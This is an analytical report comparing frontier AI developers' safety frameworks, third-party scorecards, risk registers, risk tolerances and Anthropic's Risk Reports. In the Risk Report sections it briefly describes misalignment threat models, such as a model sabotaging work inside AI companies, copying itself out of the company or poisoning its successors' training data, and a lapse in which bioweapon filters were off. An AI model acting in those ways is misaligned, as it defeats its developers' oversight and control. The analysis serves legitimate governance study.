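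Anthropic did well on audits in one domain and badly in another. The Future of Life Institute lists the commitments to third-party audits in Anthropic's framework among the company's strengths, but a reviewer of its risk assessments, looking at who had checked its tests, found "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

Several reviewers thought the developers' promises were losing value. They said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the panel's best grade for its framework.

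Comparisons over time are less reliable. Between the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the summer edition that followed, OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, xAI fell from a D to an F, and Meta rose from a D to a D+. Some of this movement may be due to changes in the assessment, since the summer edition added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

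The panel's method is also less transparent than SaferAI's, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can't tell whether a C+ means that all the reviewers thought the company mediocre or that they disagreed widely. The Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Some indicators also have little to do with risk management, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled.

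Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. Its customers run the models themselves and can add the safeguards they need. The objection is reasonable for some indicators, because a developer can't monitor use on someone else's computers. But it doesn't explain the F for safety frameworks, because Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and could have published a framework that said how it handles risks it can no longer control after release.

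### Why the rankings differ

SaferAI puts Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman, 2025) scored seven companies on what they had done to prepare for dangerous models, wherever the evidence appeared. Meta got 0% for sharing information about risks, planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon, preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse, and protecting its models against the most capable thieves. Google DeepMind got 13%, 26%, 4% and 5% in those categories, respectively.

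SaferAI gave no credit for any work outside the framework. Within the framework, Meta had described the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, and how they might come about, in more detail than most. So Meta had written a comparatively good policy, and Stein-Perlman found little else to reward. The Institute's grades fit this explanation: Google DeepMind leads Meta by one step on frameworks, C against C-, and by much more overall. (By then both companies had updated their frameworks, so the comparison is only rough.)

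SaferAI's score is more relevant to whether developers use registers, tolerances and indicators, because it covers those tools directly. AI Lab Watch is better evidence of general preparation, but only up to September 2025, when Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post announcing the rebuilt site, that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

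The three scorecards are not independent of one another. The Institute built its framework domain on SaferAI's indicators and on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own reviewers did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for another domain. When SaferAI and the Institute both find that thresholds are too vague, they are relying partly on the same evidence.

### Did the frameworks change, or the judgements?

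SaferAI had already released scores on 65 criteria in July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered them. That month, the Future of Life Institute published a sheet listing SaferAI's governance scores for five companies. The paper's two versions give later scores on the same criteria, which can be compared with the July scores to check how consistent SaferAI's scoring is.

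| Company | July 2025 sheet | Paper, first version | Paper, revised version | Framework changed after July 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 48% | 49% | 49% | No |
| OpenAI | 38% | 39% | 35% | No |
| Meta | 15% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 16% | 12% | 11% | Yes, in September |
| xAI | 23% | 19% | 16% | Yes, in August |

The last column covers the period up to October 2025, the date of the frameworks that the paper scored. Scores fell most at the two companies that had rewritten their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues identify the changes in wording that lowered them. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that would review decisions. It now refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and its mark for having an advisory committee dropped from 90% to 10%. xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but now says only that it "may"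 give outside testers some documents. Neither company explained the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies' practice got worse or only their descriptions of it.

Some judgements also changed. Anthropic's mark for clear risk owners rose from 25% to 50%, and OpenAI's mark for having people who can challenge management fell from 75% to 50%, though neither company had changed its framework. OpenAI's governance score then fell four points between the two versions of the paper, again with no new text in its framework.

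Total scores are steadier than individual marks because each criterion has little weight. Changing the mark for risk owners by 25 points changes the total by about 0.4 points. But Meta and Google DeepMind are only one point apart. If a second reader raised Meta's mark for covering the risks in the literature from 25% to 50%, its total would rise by 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 points, more than the gap between the two companies. Meta's lead is too small to mean anything, and so is Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are about 15 points from the median, and it would take many errors in the same direction to produce a gap that large.

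### Marks for writing

A framework can score well even if the company ignores it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share its test results. Their method could not deduct marks for this. They warn that ratings like theirs could encourage "safetywashing", in which a company improves only the document.

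A score can also be too low, because a company may do more than it writes down. SaferAI argues that companies have little reason to hide plans that aren't sensitive, so a gap in the framework may well reflect a gap in what the company does. This argument is more convincing for a board risk committee than for a risk register. A developer loses nothing by mentioning the committee, but a register would list the weak points of unreleased models, so the developer would have a good reason to keep it private.

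How much a low score matters also depends on what the framework is for. Vague wording and room for discretion are understandable if the framework is mainly a way for a company to work out its own practice, but regulators and the public need commitments they can check if they are to hold the company to it. Stelling and colleagues don't choose between these purposes, but they find that current frameworks suit the first better. California's law is based on the second, since it allows fines for companies that break their own frameworks.

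SaferAI also has a stake in one of the results, because it helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It discloses this in a note to the paper. G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Favouritism could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that a framework written with SaferAI's help will contain what SaferAI looks for.

Leaving G42 out would not change the median of 18%, but it would lower the peer ceiling for governance by five or six points, to around 69%, because G42 had the best marks for a management risk committee and for external audits. No other company scored above 25% for the risk committee.

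## Does any developer show that it keeps a risk register?

SaferAI's average marks cover too many topics to show whether a developer keeps a risk register. A register is worth looking for because a firm that keeps one has to bring its ratings, safeguards, indicators and plans together. NVIDIA says it has a repository of hazards. OpenAI used to rate its models on a public scorecard, which it replaced in April 2025. Anthropic publishes long risk reports that contain much of what a register would. None of the three has published a register.

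Companies publish some of what a risk register would contain, but in scattered places. The information is more useful with each risk's details in one row. Suppose a developer rates two risks as low after safeguards, one because hardly anyone could cause the harm even with the safeguards off, and the other because a single filter is blocking it. Only the inherent level, which is the rating before safeguards, shows the difference. If the filter fails, staff also need the risk owner's name so they know whom to contact.

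### NVIDIA's repository of hazards

NVIDIA refers to a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" in the safety framework it published after the Seoul summit. It scores risks by likelihood, severity and observability, which is how easily someone would notice that something had gone wrong. Manufacturers have long combined much the same three factors in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for ranking the ways a product could fail.

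The third factor is a sensible addition for AI. A chatbot that starts insulting customers and a coding model that occasionally writes a security hole might be equally likely to go wrong and do equal damage per day, so a heat map of likelihood and severity alone would give them the same colour. But the developer would hear about the insults within hours, while the security holes could spread for months.

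A hazard is only a possible source of harm, though, so a list of hazards could be only the first column of a register. Staff might consult the list when they start a project but never record the current risk in their own product. To work as a register, the repository would need to give each entry an owner, a record of safeguards and a rating of the remaining risk. Outsiders can't consult the repository, so NVIDIA's statement is the lowest grade of evidence.

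Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA and OpenAI 75% each for their systems for tracking risks, though NVIDIA's overall score was only 16%. Both 75% scores are based only on the companies' wording, so they don't show whether anyone had recently updated NVIDIA's repository.

It is still unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 show that they keep a risk register. Several of them have changed their frameworks since SaferAI scored them, so even a score of zero from that round would be poor evidence about their current documents.

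### OpenAI's scorecard, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI was closer to publishing a risk register in December 2023 than it is now. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, it promised to maintain a scorecard with four tracked risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both before and after mitigation.

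These paired ratings roughly correspond to inherent and residual risk. Under OpenAI's rule, it could deploy a model only if the rating after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop a model further only if that rating was high or below. When it released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published ratings of medium for CBRN threats and persuasion, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Anyone could check from those ratings that the rule allowed the release.

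The scorecard was still a limited risk register. It didn't give each risk an owner or an action plan, and its ratings mostly reflected what a model could do. A bank would also want to know how likely anyone was to use that ability to cause harm before rating a risk "medium".

OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. It reduced the four ratings to two thresholds, high and critical, and stopped tracking persuasion. The remaining categories were biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also replaced the scorecards with Capabilities Reports, which cover what a model can do, and added Safeguards Reports, which cover whether the protections are good enough. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both.

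The separate report on safeguards improved on the old system, which used a single word to sum up how well a model's protections worked. But readers no longer get the paired ratings. Once a model reaches the high threshold, OpenAI asks whether its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it doesn't publish a grade for the risk that remains.

### What OpenAI says it estimates

The most promising sign of a risk register in OpenAI's legal framework is the statement that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. A bank would enter both estimates in the ratings columns of its register, but OpenAI doesn't publish its estimates in the framework.

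The estimates may also be less numerical than they sound. In the same section, OpenAI says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable" with tiers that describe what a model might be able to do or help someone do. In the second of its three CBRN tiers, for example, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A probability of harm also depends on how many novices might try, how many would get past the safeguards, and how many of those would succeed, which the tier doesn't measure.

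OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation, a fourth category in the legal framework. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand.

Some of the procedures in the framework would be hard to run without a continuing record. OpenAI says it writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgement. Every six months it decides whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. After an incident, it may hold a retrospective to "address open action items", which suggests that someone keeps a list of them. OpenAI might keep these records in one register, or in a separate file for each launch.

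There is better evidence of a register for information security. OpenAI says it is certified under ISO 27001, the international standard for protecting information. Outside auditors can certify a company against this standard, unlike ISO 31000. To pass, a company has to identify its security risks, assess how likely and serious each is, give each an owner who accepts the remaining risk, and record the results. So OpenAI almost certainly keeps something very like a register for risks such as the theft of its models, and an auditor has probably seen it. The certificate is not evidence of how OpenAI handles the misuse of its models.

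Anthropic had similar plans for security. The web page that records changes to its policy still lists an October 2024 plan for an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes, with an approach aligned with ISO 27001 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic described these plans as non-binding.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes much more about individual risks than OpenAI does in its legal framework. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and began to require regular Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires one every three to six months. The first came out in February and the second on 14 August, so the third is due by mid-February 2027.

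Each report has to cover every publicly deployed model, along with any internal model that Anthropic has found to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must address at least four threats:

- Models could help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons of known kinds.
- Models could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this sort.
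- Misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, could carry out sabotage in important settings, including inside AI companies.
- Models could automate research so fully that progress becomes dangerously fast.

For each threat, Anthropic says it will present evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, describe its safeguards and their effectiveness, and analyse the remaining risk. It will then give an overall assessment, explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and set out how it plans to keep monitoring and reducing them. In the February report, Anthropic covered novel weapons under headings that resemble the columns of a register: the threat, the models, their current capabilities, the safeguards, changes to the safeguards, the overall assessment and the outlook.

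A register's owner can change an entry on the day a safeguard fails, but a Risk Report describes the position on a single date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. The August report, for example, covered the position on 15 July. Anthropic partly makes up for this with separate analyses between reports, for instance within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the kinds listed above than any model it has analysed publicly.

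The reports are also limited to catastrophes, which Anthropic defines in terms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Cyberattacks are not one of the four core threats, although OpenAI treats them as a separate category. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this omission odd. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with such attacks in practice.

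Anthropic's Risk Reports give outsiders some information that a typical risk register would not. Anthropic has to disclose noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report, cases where it failed to meet its goals, and how it decided to use new models internally. Readers can also compare each report with the previous one, whereas nobody outside a firm sees the old entry when a manager overwrites it in a register.

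### How the August report words its risk levels

Anthropic expresses its ratings in words. In February it called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low", and in August it called the risk "low". It reaches that rating through a calculation much like the one for the invented bank. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it knows about, an unknown severe kind that would show up in many situations, and an unknown severe kind that would show up only in particular contexts. For each kind it considers three factors:

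chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total risk is the sum over the three kinds. The section headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) give likelihoods in words, where the bank used numbers. They describe widespread, unknown severe misalignment as "very unlikely" and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

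Readers can reasonably interpret those phrases very differently. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%. The chance that this misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Another might choose 5% and 50%, which gives 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, more than eight times as high. Mowshowitz similarly complains that although the formula is true by definition, he doesn't know how anyone would measure the quantities in it.

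The formula didn't determine the final rating either. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic thinks its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it chose "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic referred to the same uncertainty in the system card, or launch report, for its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

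Raising a rating because the analysis might be wrong is reasonable, and it resembles the safety margin that the European code requires. But a reader who accepted every step of the argument would arrive at a different rating from Anthropic's. Mowshowitz agrees with "low" for a simpler reason. The report also claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. If that risk belongs in the total, the total can't be very low, because a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts.

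Anthropic's evidence on automated research has become weaker. The August report includes an unreleased system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best public model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports. Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detect increases in what its models can do, so a risk register entry based on those tests would look stable however capable the models became.

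### A rating that Anthropic took back

In August Anthropic also revised its February rating of the risk from biological weapons. It now thinks the risk at that time was low rather than very low. According to The Next Web, the reason is that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have recorded suspicious conversations.

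In its February report, Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a place where misuse could happen. It has since searched the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, and it thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. But finding the gap made it think other unknown gaps of this kind were more likely.

A register might not have caught the problem. If a control owner had written "filters active" in February, the entry would have been wrong for the contractor platforms, and the missing logs would have made the mistake hard to spot. Regularly testing the filters on every route into the models might have caught it. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the misalignment section, in which Anthropic examines eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or poisoning its successors' training data. He argues that reassurance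 about these eight is weak evidence about routes not on the list.

The correction is still good evidence that Anthropic publicly revises its old ratings. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but says he was wrong, because Anthropic has disclosed alarming things that it didn't have to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, also finds the reports valuable for transparency but points out that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

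Some outsiders have checked parts of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, with access to additional non-public material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed a section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the researchers say that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

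METR's work is stronger evidence than Anthropic's statements alone, because a reviewer who disagreed with a rating could say so publicly. But METR was reviewing an argument that Anthropic had written for readers. Inspecting a register would mean reading the working record that staff use and comparing it with what they did.

Anthropic tried something closer to that with one of its own models. According to The Next Web, it gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The 24-minute review called the misalignment section largely faithful but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed every detail of one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms and called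 them fair. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but the exercise did compare the public text with internal records.

### The Roadmap as an action plan

The last column of a register is for planned actions, and Anthropic publishes a separate document that does part of this job. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most of them with a single target date. In the version of 5 May 2026, they included:

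| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Share policy proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | 1 July 2026 |
| Systematically check training data and model behaviour against Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 |
| Find more ways round the safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty do | 1 January 2027 |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
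| Keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to look for problems in them | 1 January 2027 |
| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

Anthropic also logs changes to the goals. In May it moved the first phase of some experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the same staff to work on the general security improvements first. It said early discussions had also made it doubt whether isolated computer networks were feasible within the next year or two. After finishing an internal report on how long to keep user data, it decided not to set a further goal, saying other internal processes would continue that work.

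The log discloses delays, which few companies would do voluntarily. In its policy, Anthropic calls the goals public targets against which it will grade itself, and says they are not hard commitments. The public can verify some of them, such as publication of the policy proposals, but not the security goal, because the list of improvements is private and "a strong majority" could mean 60% of the items or 90%.

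The planned action in the invented bank's register had a deadline and a responsible manager. The public Roadmap has dates but doesn't name a person or role responsible for each goal. Most of its goals are also grouped by type of work, so a reader has to work out which would reduce the risk from biological weapons and which would mainly help against spies.

### One row on biological weapons

The table below is an outsider's attempt to build the missing row for biological weapons, using the fields from Campos and colleagues. OpenAI's entries come from its legal framework. Anthropic's come from its policy, its Roadmap and The Next Web's account of the August report. A blank means those documents contain nothing to enter.

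| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons of known kinds |
| Owner | Blank | Blank; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the whole Risk Report |
| Inherent level | Blank | Blank, though Anthropic says its most powerful models have this ability |
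| Residual level | Blank | Low, in the revised assessment for February 2026 |
| Risk indicators | Three capability tiers; the test scores that signal a new tier are blank | A capability threshold in words; test results go in each Risk Report |
| Control status | Blank; OpenAI says it builds safeguards against these threats | "ASL-3" protections in use; filters missing on contractor platforms until April 2026 |
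| Action plan | Blank | Better internal testing of safeguards by 1 January 2027 |

"ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of protections that includes filters on what the models will answer, vetting of users who need exemptions, and security against theft.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which publishes details about particular models in their system cards. In July 2025, for instance, it announced that it was treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and described the safeguards it had added. A reader could use such documents to fill in some of the missing entries for one model as of its launch day. To follow the risk over time, they would have to assemble a new row from each system card, and they still wouldn't have a residual risk level, because in 2025 OpenAI stopped rating the risk that remains after mitigation.

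Both companies leave the owner blank, though each could have a head of biological risk whose name it withholds, perhaps for that person's safety. Each company could still publish the role, as the bank did with its head of payment operations.

The missing rating for inherent risk, the risk without safeguards, is a bigger problem. Anthropic says its models could significantly help someone make a weapon, but that describes their capability, and its policy requires a risk rating only with safeguards in place. Without a rating for inherent risk, readers can't tell how much the "low" rating depends on the filters. They therefore can't judge whether eleven months without filters on the contractor platforms should have moved the February rating by one step, by more, or not at all.

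## Has any developer said how much risk it will accept?

No frontier developer has published a complete risk tolerance, with a severity, a probability and a time period. Some have published only the severity. OpenAI and xAI give the number of deaths or the amount of damage that they count as severe, and Meta has described the catastrophes it wants to prevent. None of the three has said how likely such an event would have to be for the company to hold a model back. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, though it never gave that level as a probability. In February 2026 it dropped that promise in favor of weighing risks against benefits.

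### How much harm counts as severe

| Company and text | Harm it defines | Probability it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI, legal framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident | Not stated |
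| xAI, framework of August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Not stated |
| Meta, framework of February 2025 | Described outcomes, such as the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with little skill | Not stated |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Existential threats, or the destabilisation of global systems | Not stated |

Some of these definitions may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated critical. The xAI and Meta entries come from the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues scored in October 2025,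 and both companies have updated their frameworks since.

The definitions differ widely. An attack that killed 500 people would count as severe harm in OpenAI's legal framework, but its death toll alone would not make it severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. It would probably not count as catastrophic in Anthropic's policy either. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic has in mind events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of Covid-19.

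A definition of severe harm doesn't limit the risk a developer will accept, because it doesn't set a maximum probability for that harm. Two developers could publish the same definition, such as more than 50 deaths, even if one would hold back any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing that in a year and the other would release a model with a one-in-ten chance. The definition does affect what a developer looks for. A developer that worries only about thousands of deaths may never study how its model could cause 500.

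### The standard in aviation

Aviation regulators publish both the severity and the probability in their risk limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration's limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, where a catastrophic failure is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Campos and colleagues calculate that this equals one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

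Regulators explain in their guidance how they arrived at one in a billion. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. That suggested a limit of one in ten million flight hours for all system failures together. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to each type of failure, and the combined limit is about a hundred times higher.

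An engineer can design to that number. If an aircraft can't land without its flight computer, a computer that fails once in 100,000 hours fails 10,000 times too often. If the aircraft carries two computers that fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion, which is within the limit. An engineer at an AI company who is deciding whether a model needs one filter against weapons questions or two has no published number to design to.

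AI also has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour. A limit per conversation would allow the total risk to grow as more people used a model, while a limit per year would require a developer to make each conversation safer as use grew.

Campos and colleagues offer a sample sentence for AI that caps the chance of damage to critical infrastructure at 10% per year. They describe the harm in words because they think full quantification is too difficult for now, but they still want a number for the probability. The 10% is only an example, and it would be a loose limit, since it would permit a 65% chance of at least one such event over ten years (1 − 0.9^10). The format is more useful than the figure, and Meta could have adopted that format by adding a percentage and a time period to each of the catastrophic outcomes it had already described in 2025.

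### Rules for accepting risk

Several companies have published a rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In its legal framework, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It says it considers the scale and probability of harm and allows a safety margin. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule it out. It also treats the results of one-off capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

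These are sensible precautions, and the first probably makes OpenAI apply safeguards earlier than it otherwise would. But they are margins around a limit that OpenAI hasn't published, so readers of its framework can't tell how far the company is from the level of risk it would refuse, as they could with the invented bank's two-point margin.

OpenAI has since added more steps to the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, but these still require a definition of how safe a system must be.

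xAI has come closest to a numerical rule. In its August 2025 framework, it made deployment conditional on a model answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. xAI called this a risk acceptance criterion, but the number measures how well a safeguard works, so it is closer to a key control indicator. If every attempt were independent, someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be well above or below that. To turn the one-in-20 rule into a limit on the chance of 100 deaths, xAI would also have to estimate how many people would try and how many of them could use what they learned.

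Google DeepMind has declined to set criteria for accepting misalignment risk. This is understandable, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model has dangerous aims that tests missed. OpenAI has a similar difficulty and calls most of its risk tiers for loss of control exploratory. But without criteria, Google DeepMind's managers could accept almost any level of misalignment risk without breaking a published rule.

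Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, and all of them got less than 25% for defining a risk tolerance because none had combined a severity with a probability. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also tended to say they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, often without making clear who would decide.

Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit tolerance would make it obvious when a company had lowered its standards. People would notice if a company raised its tolerance from 1% a year to 3%, but few outside the company could tell if it kept the word "acceptable" and applied it more loosely.

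### Anthropic's new rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It didn't put a probability on those levels. When a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic needed the matching set of safeguards in place before it could go ahead.

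Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed this in February, and the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the new approach. Anthropic now aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their downsides for the world as a whole. Each Risk Report must explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks.

The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let R be the risk that remains after safeguards, T the most risk the company will tolerate, and B the expected benefit, measured on the same scale as the risk:

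- Under the old rule, Anthropic could proceed if R ≤ T.
- Under the new one, it can proceed if B > R.

T stays the same until somebody changes it, but B can grow. A company that expects its next model to cure diseases could justify taking more risk with it than with the last one, and the second rule sets no upper limit on that risk. Under the same rule, the invented bank could accept longer payment outages in any year when its new services were especially valuable to customers.

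There is a good argument for counting benefits. If a model would save many lives, refusing to release it because of a tiny risk could do more harm than good. A fixed tolerance can also account for benefits, because whoever sets it can consider them in advance. Weighing them case by case is a problem because the developer estimates both the risks and the benefits while it has a model ready to sell.

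Anthropic's first attempt shows how hard the benefit side is to check. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated all four of its priority risks low or very low and concluded that its work to date had passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Its reason was that the work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as choosing especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical and informing the world about the technology. Much of the benefit therefore came from Anthropic's own presence among the leading developers, which its staff have an obvious reason to value highly.

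Anthropic says in the changelog for its policy that Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the overall ratings in the February report are in words. One of the few figures is in a footnote on sabotage by AI models, where Anthropic gave a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of the scale of effect it was worried about. This can't serve as a tolerance without a starting probability, because a 50% increase could mean a rise from 1% to 1.5% or from 10% to 15%.

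Anthropic also separated what it plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. The two differ widely for models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic plans to extend its current protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models would not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this would probably require security at about "SL4", a level devised by the research organisation RAND to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

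The recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". That phrase is the closest the policy comes to a risk appetite statement, and it is about as precise as the bank's "low appetite for interruptions". Keeping risks "reliably low" is a goal for the whole industry, so Anthropic can fall short of it without breaking a promise.

### The case for not pausing alone

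Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so a company that pauses to improve its safeguards may only let companies with weaker ones take the lead. That company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

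Whether the argument works depends on three quantities. Suppose a careful developer's models add an annual risk a, and everyone else's models add b. If the careful developer pauses, the others gain customers and staff, and their risk rises to b′. For small risks, the total is about a + b without the pause and b′ with it. Pausing makes the world less safe only if:

b′ − b > a

In an invented example, a careful developer's models add 0.1% risk and its competitors' models add 1%, which rises to 1.2% if the careful developer pauses. Pausing then raises the total risk from 1.1% to 1.2%. But if the careful developer's own models add 0.5%, pausing lowers the total from 1.5% to 1.2%. The argument against pausing therefore gets weaker as the developer's own models become more dangerous. Anthropic publishes a rating in words that helps readers judge the risk from its own models, but no estimate of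 how much riskier its competitors would become if it paused.

The comparison should also include the effect of continuing to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a responsible leading company can get others to copy its safety practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. He says he has seen this happen when new recruits told the companies they turned down why they had chosen Anthropic. But he admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If competition from Anthropic makes its rivals hurry, b is already higher than it would be without Anthropic, and a pause might reduce it.

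Critics also object that the change weakens promises made in advance. In his commentary on the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz points out that the original idea was for a company to agree in advance how it would respond if a certain thing happened. He now expects Anthropic and other leading developers to modify a threshold, or find a way round it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks companies should need much better reasons to relax their rules, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold, and should sometimes keep to a rule that looks foolish even when doing so has real drawbacks. He would still allow rules to be relaxed, because otherwise nobody would dare to make them strict.

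He also expects the leading developers to respond to an obviously risky model even if it doesn't technically cross a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made good decisions about what to release. This is some reassurance about the people now in charge, but a written tolerance is most useful when those people are replaced or come under pressure.

GovAI cautions that the Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and this matters more under the new rule. An outsider who doubted Anthropic's word could previously at least ask whether a required safeguard was in place, but now also has to judge Anthropic's estimate of the good it does.

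Anthropic did keep some commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk |
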